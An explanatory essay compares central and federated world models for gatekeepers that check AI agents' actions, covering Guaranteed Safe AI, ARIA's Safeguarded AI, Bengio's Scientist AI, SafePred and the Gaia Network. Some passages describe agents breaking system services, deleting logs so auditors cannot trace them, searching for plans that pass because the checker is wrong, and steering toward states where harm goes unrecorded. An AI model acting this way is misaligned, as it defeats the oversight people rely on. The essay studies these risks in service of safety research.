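# Centralized versus federated world models for checking AI actions

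## How an AI action is checked against a model of the world

Some proposals for safe AI would put a checker between an AI system and the world. The system proposes an action, the checker predicts what the action would cause, and the action goes ahead only if the predicted effects are acceptable. The checker needs a *world model* to make this prediction, which is a description of how some part of the world behaves. Examples include a set of equations for the flow of power through a grid and a neural network that predicts what a computer will do after a given command.

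Someone has to write the world model, correct it and take responsibility for its mistakes. One body could maintain a single authoritative model for everyone, called a *central model*. Or a hospital, a bank and a grid operator could each maintain a model of the part of the world it knows, and a check could draw on several of these *federated models*. Who maintains the model directly affects safety, because a checker can stop only the harms that its model predicts.

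The framework behind most of this discussion comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Developers now mostly search for examples of bad behaviour and patch what they find. They cannot test every input, and a powerful system may itself create conditions that no test covered. Two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, compared AI with bridge building in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. By Ammann's account, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers today can state a bridge's chance of failure under a given load. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for statements of that kind about AI systems.

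### Why a check on outcomes needs a model

Many safety filters work without a world model. A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions or leaked passwords can decide from the text alone. The text may not be enough to check an agent, which is a language model that operates software or machinery as well as answering questions. *DreamGuard* (2026), a proposed checker for agents, describes this change as a move from content moderation to action safety.

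*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an observed case in which an agent setting up a software project finds that the machine has the wrong version of Python and proposes to change it. The command contains nothing objectionable, and the change does get the project running. But the machine's package manager and some critical services depend on the old version, so the change breaks them, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system. The same command would do no harm on a spare machine with nothing else on it. A filter that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases, because only the machine differs. The paper's other example is an agent that cleans up old logs, which leaves later auditors with nothing to trace.

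### One action, from proposal to verdict

The Python change illustrates how the framework works. Any kind of AI can have proposed it, because Dalrymple and colleagues make no assumption about how the proposing system works internally. The proposal goes to the *gatekeeper*, which is the whole checking system and has three parts.

The world model takes the machine's current state and the proposed command and predicts what would happen, such as the project running, the package manager failing, or some services stopping. It has to do this for actions nobody has yet taken, which is harder than extending a pattern in past data. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives an example from driving. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility itself changes the risk,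 which is a causal question.

The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. Here it might include the rule that no action may stop a service other users rely on. Ammann explained on The Cognitive Revolution that people normally write the specification in terms of the world model. So if the model has no variable for services, nobody can write this rule.

The *verifier* then checks whether, according to the model, the action meets the specification. In the framework's strongest form, it produces a proof that outsiders can audit. In weaker forms, it produces an upper limit on the probability of a violation, which the gatekeeper compares with a threshold people chose in advance. The Python change fails, so the agent has to propose another action, perhaps creating an isolated environment with its own copy of Python, and the check starts again. Once an action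 has passed, a monitor can compare what happens with what the model predicted and hand control to a more conservative backup system if the two differ.

SafePred is a working but modest gatekeeper. A language model predicts the short-term and long-term effects of each candidate action and lists the policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score, and if no candidate scores low enough, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. This is evidence that the loop can run on real software tasks, but SafePred doesn't prove that an action is safe, because both the prediction and the comparison with policy are judgements by a language model.

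### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if its builders succeeded.

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit model. Assumptions about the world stay buried in the AI system's training data and design.
- **Level 1:** A trained simulator predicts effects, but people cannot read how it arrives at them.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test it by asking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already written.
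- **Level 3:** The checker uses one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with AI help, which human experts in the field have audited in full.
- **Level 4:** The models come with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** The developers prove the safety property for every possible world, so that nothing depends on a description of this one.

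SafePred belongs at level 1. The question of who keeps the model becomes pressing at level 3, because no single expert can audit a description of both a hospital and a power grid. Ammann described a model made of components, with different experts examining different parts. She expected builders to mix levels, using physics-based proofs for hardware and looser models with wide margins for messier things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and notes that they are still hard to build.

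Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model broadly, as a single model, a set of models, or a probability distribution over models. They do not require the models in a set to have the same author or maintainer, so the framework would allow either a ministry that writes every model or a thousand firms that each describe their own plant.

### What model error does to a guarantee

A proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is right. Suppose a plan has n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most e, given that it was right at every earlier step. Then the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n. If the verifier has proved the plan safe in the model, the plan is safe in the world whenever the model is right at every step, so it is safe with probability at least (1 − e)^n.

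| Error per step (e) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that errs once in a thousand steps would be very good by most standards, but over a thousand steps it supports a guarantee of only 37%. A plan may be much safer than this lower bound, because many errors do no harm (a wrong estimate of how long an installation takes, for example), but the proof can't show that it is.

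However, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An AI system that searches through thousands of plans for one that passes the check will tend to find plans that pass because the model is wrong about them. A value of e measured on ordinary actions is then too low for the actions that reach the gatekeeper. An attacker who tampers with the model's data can produce the same effect.

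It is also unclear how to get a trustworthy value of e. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which learned models come with a measurable abstraction error, roughly the gap between a simplified model and the environment it represents. The more familiar method, testing predictions against records, can mislead. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven predictors on recorded runs of agents in digital workflows and simulated household tasks. A predictor could have fairly high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky actions, because most actions are harmless. If two actions in a hundred are dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is 98% accurate. Several predictors also became much worse at catching risks beyond the first step, and the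 tests looked only six actions ahead in the digital workflows and three in the household tasks.

The same researchers ran live agents with and without a compulsory check. For agents using the model GPT-5.6-Terra in the digital workflows, the score for staying within safety boundaries rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, while the score for completing the task fell from 89.8 to 85.2. In the household tasks, the share of runs that ended in confirmed safe success fell for three of the four models and rose by more than half for the fourth. On average, the check multiplied the amount of text the models had to process by about six in the digital workflows and three in the household tasks.

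In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with the real result of running each candidate action in an isolated copy of the environment, which removes most of the error about the next step. This did not improve the safety score with the model Qwen3.5-27B, which was 84.7, compared with 85.1 using ordinary predictions. An action can be harmless in itself and still leave the agent in a position from which later actions do harm. The formula assumes that the verifier has proved the whole plan safe, which a gatekeeper that checks one step at a time has not done.

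*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by the paper's co-author Ammann, addresses model error by arguing that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. A model can claim that tomorrow's temperature will stay below 50 degrees rather than predict the exact temperature, and this is enough if the claim is true and temperatures below 50 are safe. Less precise claims are wrong less often, so e falls, but they also make the model more cautious. Ammann gives the example of a toxicity model that is sound but useless because it is uncertain about every substance and therefore advises against making any of them.

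The reply also defends short horizons. In one design, the checker looks only about two steps ahead and verifies that a simpler, more trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the next steps would take the system outside the region where recovery is possible, the simpler controller takes over. This deals with the difficulty about later steps, as long as the simpler controller is trustworthy. The risk of error still accumulates over a thousand short checks, because each one could be wrong. A monitor can help by detecting a wrong prediction while the damage is still reversible, but some damage cannot be reversed.

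One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who had attended the drafting workshop for the original paper, called the claim that sound and informative approximations are feasible "risible". Another asked how anyone would produce such approximations for human psychology. The first commenter also complained that advocates discuss feasibility in terms of closed, well-understood domains but justify the work's importance in terms of current or near-future AI in general. These objections have less force against a proposal that stays within closed domains, of which power grids are the standard example. Grid operators already model their grids, so a gatekeeper for a grid would start from models that someone else owns.

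### Four choices inside "central or federated"

The phrase "central or federated" covers four choices, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

A model's *maintainer* is the party that writes it, updates it and is responsible for it. A public agency could maintain the whole model, or each operator could maintain the description of its own equipment.

Separate maintainers can still share a language for their models by agreeing on terms, units and a mathematical form. Without some agreement like this, a specification written for one model can't be interpreted in another. Existing proposals differ in emphasis. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, leans towards a common formal language, while the Gaia Network would link many local models.

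A verifier can check an action against a *merged model*, which is a single model assembled from parts that different parties supply and continue to own. This lets the verifier follow an effect from one party's domain into the next. Alternatively, the verifier can query each party's model separately and combine the answers, which lets the owners keep their details private.

A gatekeeper that consults several world models needs a rule for when they disagree. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, where one unknown member is right. Suppose there are five members and the gatekeeper blocks any action with more than a 1% risk of harm. If four members put the risk at zero and the fifth puts it at 4%, the average is 0.8% and the action passes, even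 though the fifth member may be right. The committee can be sure that the true risk is no higher than its estimate only if it uses the most cautious member's estimate. Because a single wild theory could then block everything, Bengio and colleagues soften the rule by weighting each theory's prediction of harm by how plausible the theory is given the data. When the theories belong to firms or governments, someone has to set those weights, and whoever does so has considerable central power even if they wrote none of the models.

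### Three tests

An arrangement for keeping world models can fail in three main ways, and each supplies a test.

*Consistency* means that the models used in a check do not contradict each other and that actions approved separately are also safe together. Models with a single owner can still be inconsistent. Zou notes that one system's simulators, planning components, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different interpretation of acceptable risk.

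Resistance to *manipulation* means that no party, including the AI system being checked, can alter the result of a check by deliberately changing a model, its data or its reports. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that steers towards unusual states in which harm occurs but is not recorded.

*Coverage* means that the models in use represent every situation and effect that matters for safety. A *coverage gap* is anything that matters for safety but that no model represents. The mathematical limits on risk that Bengio and colleagues derive hold only if the true theory had some weight from the start. Even the most cautious member of their committee cannot predict a harm that is missing from every member's theory.

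## Building and keeping one authoritative model

David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed an early and ambitious plan for a central model in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). AI systems and human experts would together build one formal description of the world, and a powerful AI would do all its planning inside it. The planner would get its information about the world only from this model. Human representatives would review the resulting plan and decide whether to carry it out.

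The plan depends on what Dalrymple called the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model can describe enough of the world, accurately enough, to get humanity through the period of greatest danger from AI, and that a group of humans can still understand the whole model, as scientists collectively understand existing science.

AI services would write most of the model, and humans would review it much as programmers review each other's code. Some of these services would look for sequences of events that the model allows but that people would find very surprising, since these may reveal mistakes. A version-control system, like those used for software, would record every edit, who reviewed it, and where reviewers deferred to one another or agreed to disagree. A separate store would hold people's preferences, which would need adjusting whenever the underlying model changed.

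Experts could share one model without agreeing on exact probabilities, as long as they all accepted a range. Where the science is uncertain, the model would contain that range, and a plan would have to be acceptable across all of it. If dam engineers put the chance of a failure at between 1 and 3 in 10,000, for example, the verifier would use 3 in 10,000.

Dalrymple then turned the plan into a research programme at ARIA. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called the world model a "root of trust" because every proof about an AI system's effects would depend on it. Teams of humans would therefore have to audit the model, and both people and proof-checking software would have to be able to read the language it is written in.

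He wanted a framework in which others could list what the world contains, rather than a complete list written by ARIA. He gave differential equations as an example, since a physicist can use them to describe a pendulum and an epidemiologist an outbreak, without either adopting the other's terms. But he also wanted the resulting models to connect, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and a new vaccine changes the course of an epidemic.

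The programme's intellectual property rules followed the same division. The language and platform would be open source, and the teams that built models for particular industries would own those models. Dalrymple hoped the platform would eventually let many parties check proofs from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed norms.

### One language and one proof checker

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a second thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* centres on a common mathematical foundation for many modelling languages. A grid operator might describe power flows with differential equations, equipment failures with a Markov process (in which a system moves between states at random) and the work of repair crews with a Petri net (a diagram of items moving through a process). A proof about the whole grid has to connect all three models.

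Ammann is betting that category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, can connect different kinds of models. Petri nets, electronic circuits and the internal structure of a computer program can all be treated as objects related by specific rules, so one system could store and combine them. She compares this to the relational model for databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis for the query language SQL. Companies that use this common language still keep their data in separate databases.

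Many people are contributing to this one language. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded projects lists 22 theory projects that are meant to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

The second element is a database for models, specifications and proofs, in which contributors can branch and merge. Suppose a transformer can carry 100 megawatts and now carries 50. One engineer creates a branch, a separate working version of the model, and adds a 30-megawatt data centre. Another adds a 40-megawatt bus depot in a different branch. Each branch stays within the limit, but the merged model has a load of 120 megawatts. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so it could combine the two edits without warning. Ammann's database would instead merge structured objects and report which constraint the combination violates. It would also keep rejected attempts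 so that an auditor could review them later.

The database can also refuse a change that arrives without a proof. Someone who wants to record that the grid stays stable after the loss of any one line would have to submit a proof, and the checker would reject the entry if the proof failed. The checker would not have to recheck the whole database for each new entry. Any theorem in the database would be true if the checker works and the theorem's assumptions are right. The transformer's rating is one of those assumptions. If its real limit is 80 megawatts, the transformer will overheat at a load of 90 even though the proof that 90 is safe remains valid in the model.

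A shared checker can be small because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. Ammann's standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number, much like energy, to every state of a system. If the number always falls as the system runs, the system settles down. Finding such a function for a grid controlled by a neural network may be very hard, but an untrusted AI can do the searching because people need to trust only the checker.

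The last element is a local copy of the database for each AI agent. Agents would read and write their own copies, which would synchronise later, so that many agents could work on proofs without waiting for each other. Two copies can disagree until they synchronise. This does little harm in proof search, because the merge reveals the conflict. The delay matters more for a gatekeeper. If one copy approves the data centre and another approves the depot, and both connect before the copies synchronise, the overload happens before the merge reveals it. A gatekeeper built on this database would need one agreed current version at the moment of the check, or some way to reserve capacity first.

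| Part of the design | Who supplies it | How many versions |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling language | Theory teams funded by ARIA | One common definition |
| Proof checker | The programme's open-source toolkit | One shared checker |
| Models of particular domains | Experts and AI agents in each field | Many, with branches |
| Working copies | Each agent | Many, synchronised later |
| Acceptable risks | The people affected, through deliberation | Varies with the application |

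So the design centralises the language and the proof checker much more than the content. A bank and a hospital could use the same language and checker without showing each other their models. Ammann also wants organisations to be able to rely on each other's proofs, which requires good evidence that a proof concerns the system actually in use. She suggests drawing on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

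A gatekeeper still needs a way to identify the authoritative branch. A proof checker cannot provide one, because two branches can contain different transformer ratings and equally valid proofs. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance, standards and governance after that date among her open questions.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had planned to give £18m to a single British institution to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The agency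 moved the £18m to the toolkit.

The programme's political strategy also changed. Dalrymple's first thesis included a simple game-theoretic model of two rivals deciding whether to restrict themselves to AI with safety guarantees. He argued that cooperation could become rational if the restricted route took less than 15 years and kept more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. The programme was meant to persuade the world that such a route existed. By May 2026, Ammann considered a timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely, and she redirected the programme towards making society more resilient.

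ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives a related reason. The founders had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not openly release high-risk, dual-use AI, which ARIA now regards as false. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems that pass through it. If anyone can obtain a dangerous system and run it without a gatekeeper, strengthening the things it might attack makes more sense.

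ARIA therefore dropped a planned funding call for physical applications such as grids and is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, although the existing physical projects will run to completion. Proofs have good precedent in this narrower field. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such results support the toolkit, but they are much weaker evidence for an authoritative model that would have to include epidemics and supply chains.

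### Many theories under one maintainer

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes using a single AI system as the central model, instead of a model that humans write piece by piece. The system would hold a probability distribution over many theories of the world and block actions that would be harmful under plausible theories.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests giving each theory a starting weight, called its prior, that is higher for shorter theories. If the weight is proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the theory's length in bits, each extra bit halves the weight. The system then multiplies each weight by the probability the theory assigned to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to one. These rescaled weights are the posterior, which measures how plausible each theory is given the evidence.

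The system then has to decide which theories are plausible enough to block an action. Under a rule that Bengio and colleagues analysed in 2024, it ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk of harm that any remaining theory predicts. For example, a gatekeeper with a 5% limit blocks an action if any remaining theory predicts a risk above 5%.

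| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 0% |
| D | 4% | 30% |
| E | 1% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is 2.1%, so a gatekeeper that used the average would allow the action. With α at 0.1, the rule keeps A, B and C and also allows the action. Lowering α to 0.03 makes the rule keep D as well, and it then rejects the action.

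A lower α gives more safety. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops out of the set. For 95% confidence when the true theory has a prior weight of one in a thousand, this bound requires α to be below 0.00005. With α that low, many improbable theories can also stay in the set, and any one of them can block an action.

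In their experiment, the strongest guarantee left an agent with very little it could do, even in a small game. The agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward went above a threshold. The hidden variables that determined the rewards had 1,024 possible settings, and the agent's list of theories included the right one. Over 10,000 games, a very low α, which gave the strongest guarantee, produced few explosions but little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost every action. An α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. Values in between performed about as well as a simple average of the theories.

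The proposal has since grown into a design called Scientist AI, which Bengio is developing at the nonprofit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns to approximate the posterior directly. Its training data distinguish between facts and people's claims. If a company reports that its drug is safe, the data record only that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate whether the drug is safe. Training never rewards the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers, which is meant to keep it from acquiring its own goals. When it serves as a guardrail, it compares the predicted harm from an action with the predicted harm from withholding it, and blocks the action if the first exceeds the second by too much.

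The paper's main theorem sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but they have not measured them in a working system. They also specify what converting documents into facts and claims must achieve, but they do not supply a finished method for doing it.

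LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and the team has proposed experiments to test them. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by missing data. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and worry that it may arrive too late to matter.

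A predictor that holds many theories is still centralized, because whoever trains it chooses the prior, collects the data and decides when to release a new version. A hospital can contribute its records as evidence, but it cannot add its own theory or correct a prediction about its wards. In a federated arrangement, the hospital would maintain its own model, perhaps using records that nobody else may see, and would be responsible for the model's mistakes.

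Theories within one posterior are all tested against the same data, so new evidence can settle a dispute between them by shifting their weights. Two firms with private data may have no common evidence that could settle their disputes, and either may gain from a lenient prediction. A single maintainer avoids that problem but could choose a prior or a dataset that makes the model favour the maintainer's interests. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but their theorem does not cover it. Their guarantee also applies to only one predictor, and they leave whether several would be safe together to future work.

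### Small central models already in use

Researchers have built central models on a much smaller scale, as guardrails for individual AI agents. Chen and colleagues' gatekeeper, SafePred, has one world model and one set of policies. To create the policies, a language model reads an organisation's safety documents, extracts the rules and merges those that overlap. The designers add a general rule against drifting from the task.

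For each check, the world model receives the screen state, the proposed action, the task, the policies, the recent steps and the agent's current plan. It predicts the long-term effects in a single description, because simulating later steps one by one would let errors build up. On WASP, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in web content, agents with SafePred did up to 21.4% better at their tasks than agents with guardrails that looked only at the current step.

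Chen and colleagues also trained a small version on about 1,500 examples produced by larger models. Its safety performance was comparable to that of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. One team could maintain such a model while thousands of organisations ran copies on their own machines, so a central model doesn't have to run in one place.

Whether an agent has to obey the model matters too. Zhao and colleagues, whose tests of predictive guardrails showed mixed results, compared a compulsory check with predictions that the agent could consult or ignore. In digital workflows, the optional predictions lowered the safety score for two of the four models and raised it by at most 2.6 points for the other two. The compulsory check raised it for all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. These results favour a model whose checks the agent cannot ignore.

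It is less clear that the content of the predictions produced the gains, because some of the improvement remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions. Making an agent stop and reconsider may help even if the world model is wrong. To justify the work of building it, a central model would need to help more than this pause does, and safety scores alone cannot show whether it does.

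### The case for one model, and the objections

With one authoritative version, auditors know what to examine, and a correction reaches every later check. If fifty operators each have their own description of the same type of transformer, someone has to find and correct fifty mistakes. A central model can also reveal interactions, such as the combined load of the data centre and the depot, which neither engineer could see in a separate branch. If a check goes wrong, investigators know which body was responsible for the model and can find out from the version history who approved the faulty part.

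The first two benefits do not require a single owner. A merged model whose parts belong to different parties can also show the overloaded transformer, if the parts share a language and the verifier can see them together. Clear responsibility is harder to achieve with several owners, because each can blame another's assumptions.

Critics doubt that anyone could build a model with the scope Dalrymple first had in mind. Several raised objections in the discussion of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation of the Open Agency Architecture. One commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry responded to the idea that the model would need to cover only "quantum chemistry and higher levels". The commenter wrote that simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and that researchers still cannot reliably predict whether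 a material will be a superconductor. Another asked whether a model of a computer would have to include every undiscovered security flaw.

Supporters replied that the model would be a coarse projection of the world, not a full simulation. It would not have to list every security flaw, because it could reject any action unless it could rule out with high confidence that the action would exploit one. Like Ammann's sound but inexact models, it would be easier to build but would reject many useful actions. The commenter who had raised the security question accepted that judging one action is easier than judging a whole computer, but doubted that any competitive method for judging actions was in sight.

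A working example would help settle the matter, but the plan's supporters were slow to produce one. The explanation suggested a demonstration in the video game Super Mario. One co-author, reviewing the explanation later, was most concerned that there were still no prototypes after two years. ARIA later invited proposals for small, self-contained prototypes, including some in Atari games.

A single authoritative model would also take a lot of work to review. Davidad responded to this concern in 2022 by pointing out that Google had several billion lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. This shows that large groups can review an enormous formal text. But programmers can run code to see whether it works, while reviewers of a world model have to check whether it accurately describes a hospital or a river. Distant reviewers may lack knowledge that only local people have.

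The objection about power would remain even if the model were accurate. Whoever controls the authoritative version decides which harms the gatekeeper can recognise, and so which actions can go ahead. The model would also attract attackers, because poisoning it could affect every check at once. The Open Agency Architecture would have given stakeholders a vote, possibly weighted, but someone would have had to choose the stakeholders and the weights. Dalrymple warned in the first thesis that a reliable method for making AI follow any specification could be used with specifications that ignored some of the people affected. He set aside part of the programme for research on collective decisions about acceptable risk, and Ammann has kept that part.

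Open-source tools reduce this power to some extent. Anyone can check a published proof, so the maintainer cannot fake one, and critics can make a branch with the assumptions they think are right. But their branch affects what an AI system does only if a gatekeeper uses it. Outsiders would also need a right to challenge the official version and an independent body to hear the challenge, and software cannot provide either.

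One commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* thought that governance and coordination would be harder than the technical work, and ARIA's retreat from hoping for international consensus supports that view. The designers of the Gaia Network present their federated proposal as more practical and incremental. A central model can also start small. A grid operator or a hospital group can maintain an authoritative model for its own AI systems without waiting for a treaty, but an action that affects both the grid and the hospital will then have to pass a check involving both models.

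## Checking an action against many local models

A gatekeeper consulting a grid operator and a hospital could ask each for a prediction or for confirmation of a fact. *Gaia Network* (Leventov and Kaufmann, 2023) proposes a web of connected models that supply predictions. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent bodies sign statements of fact, which a hub then checks against a fixed policy.

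### How models in the Gaia Network exchange estimates

Leventov and Kaufmann compare their design to the World Wide Web, with causal models in place of pages. Anyone can host a *Gaia agent*, a program containing a model of one thing, such as a particular field, or of a class of things, such as all farms. Each model has a machine-readable *context* that states what the model is about, which sensors and data streams it reads, which equipment its outputs control, and how all of these correspond to its internal variables. A model of one field might read a rain gauge and satellite images and control an irrigation pump.

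*Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, uses the example of a plant geneticist who has tested a new strain of maize. The geneticist labels the improvement in yield with a name from a shared catalogue. The software then retrieves other studies' findings for that quantity from the network and combines them into a starting estimate. It updates this estimate with the geneticist's own field data, which never leave the geneticist's computer. The network passes the new estimate to every other study of the same quantity and up to more general models, such as a forecast of the world's food supply.

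Two fields of science may use the same word for different things. Contributors can then publish a translation model, which the designers call a lens, that also records how much meaning the translation loses.

Agents have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If farm B adopts farm A's estimate and republishes it with small changes, farm A may mistake it for independent confirmation, and both farms become more confident without any new data. A researcher can switch off the imported estimates to see what the local data show alone, but a network of thousands of agents would have to make this correction automatically.

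### Partial pooling

Kaufmann describes the statistical method behind this exchange as federated partial pooling. A farm with little data of its own relies mostly on other farms' findings, and relies on them less as it collects more data.

Suppose the new strain raises yields by 10% on average across all farms. The true gain varies from farm to farm with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single trial plot is a noisy guide to its farm's true gain, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best estimate for a farm with n plots is:

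estimate = w × (the farm's own average) + (1 − w) × (the average for all farms), where w = n / (n + 4)

The 4 is the ratio of the two variances, 20² divided by 10². For a farm whose own plots show an average gain of 30%, the estimate changes with the number of plots as follows.

| Trial plots | Weight on the farm's own data | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
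| 16 | 80% | 26% |
| 36 | 90% | 28% |

Pooling keeps a farmer from overreacting to one lucky plot, but it can also weaken a warning. If a farm's only plot shows a 30% loss, the formula gives an estimated gain of 2%, and the model's probability that the strain really reduces this farm's yield by a fifth is under 1%. This is reasonable if the farm is ordinary and the plot was unlucky, but the estimate is badly wrong if the farm has a rare soil on which the strain fails. The *Illustrated Primer* recommends splitting a quantity into categories when it turns out to cover several different things, so the rare soil would get its own average. Someone has to notice the soil first, and the farmer is more likely to do so than anyone looking at the average for all farms.

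### Rival models of the same thing

In the Gaia Network, several models of the same domain can coexist, whereas Wikipedia has one article on each subject that editors have to agree on. Each user chooses the model that predicts best for their purposes. Agents would score models in a common unit based on *free energy*, which is roughly the gap between a model's predictions and later observations.

Rival models are useful because a model that gives a possibility zero probability can never learn about it from data. Leventov and Kaufmann point out that modellers routinely rule out possibilities by accident when they choose too simple a structure. A rival with a different structure may include the missing possibility. However, competition on accuracy mostly rewards models that predict common events well. Until a once-in-a-century flood occurs, a flood model that is slightly better in ordinary years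 will beat one that would predict that flood correctly.

Each agent also chooses how much weight to give the others, perhaps based on reputation, the publisher's credentials or outside checks on the data. At least in the short term, the combined estimate therefore depends on which agent computes it, so two gatekeepers could reach different verdicts on the same action. The designers expect agents to converge on similar weights as evidence about quality builds up. They also argue that the network would resist contamination by bad models because it never deletes earlier knowledge.

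How agents combine rival estimates also matters for safety. According to the *Illustrated Primer*, the network would average the numbers that describe each estimate, such as its mean and spread. Suppose one model predicts a 20% gain in yield and another predicts a 20% loss, each give or take 5 points. With equal weights, the average is no change, give or take 5 points. A gatekeeper using this average would assign almost no probability to a large loss, even though one of the models predicts one. If it instead kept the two predictions separate and gave each a probability of one half, it would assign about an even chance to a large loss. A safety check should therefore query rival models individually, which the network allows because pooling does not erase them.

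### From a plan to a predicted outcome

A *decision engine* is software that uses the network to evaluate plans. In the *Illustrated Primer*, a food company uses one to choose among investments in precision farming, crop genetics and soil restoration. Suppliers have given the company limited access to their models. The engine queries all these models, simulates each combination of investments under different assumptions about climate and pests, and returns the options with the best trade-offs.

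The designers argue that decision engines could also work as a distributed gatekeeper. An engine would simulate an AI system's proposed action, average the results over everything the models are unsure about, and compare the risk with safety limits the network's users had set in advance.

Suppose an AI system that manages a large farm proposes planting a thirstier crop. According to the farm's model, the crop will need 2 million cubic metres of groundwater in a normal year and 4 million in a dry year, and 30% of years are dry. The local water authority has its own model. It predicts that the town's wells will fail with a probability of 0.1% if the farm pumps 2 million and 3% if it pumps 4 million. The decision engine combines the two models:

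0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 3% = 0.97%

If the safety limit is 1%, the plan passes. But the water authority assumed average rainfall when it calculated the 3%, and the farm pumps 4 million only when rain is scarce. If the wells have a 10% chance of failing in a dry year, the total risk is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.07%, and the plan should be rejected. The answer can be wrong even if both models are accurate, because the engine passed on the amount of pumping but not the drought that caused it.

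Leventov and Kaufmann intend the simulations to include dependencies like this one, but they list as an open question whether messages between agents are enough for the network to learn good models at every level. The engine also has to identify the water authority as a party to consult. If nobody has linked the farm's pumping to the town's wells, the network has a coverage gap, even though it contains good models of both.

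### Why the designers prefer it to the Open Agency Architecture

Work on Gaia began in 2018, before Dalrymple published his plan for a central model. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page describes the two as related but not directly descended from each other. Leventov and Kaufmann share many of Dalrymple's aims but disagree with him, mainly about how to organise the work.

In Dalrymple's plan, building the world model and acting on it are separate stages, but a Gaia agent observes its part of the world, predicts, and acts or recommends an action in one short loop. The designers say that this gives every agent "epistemic skin in the game", because it soon finds out whether its predictions were right. They expect such models to be harder for an AI system to exploit than one enormous model of civilisation. Their argument is convincing for a farm's irrigation, where a mistake becomes visible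 within a season. It is weaker for rare or irreversible harms, because the model's error may be discovered only after the harm has happened.

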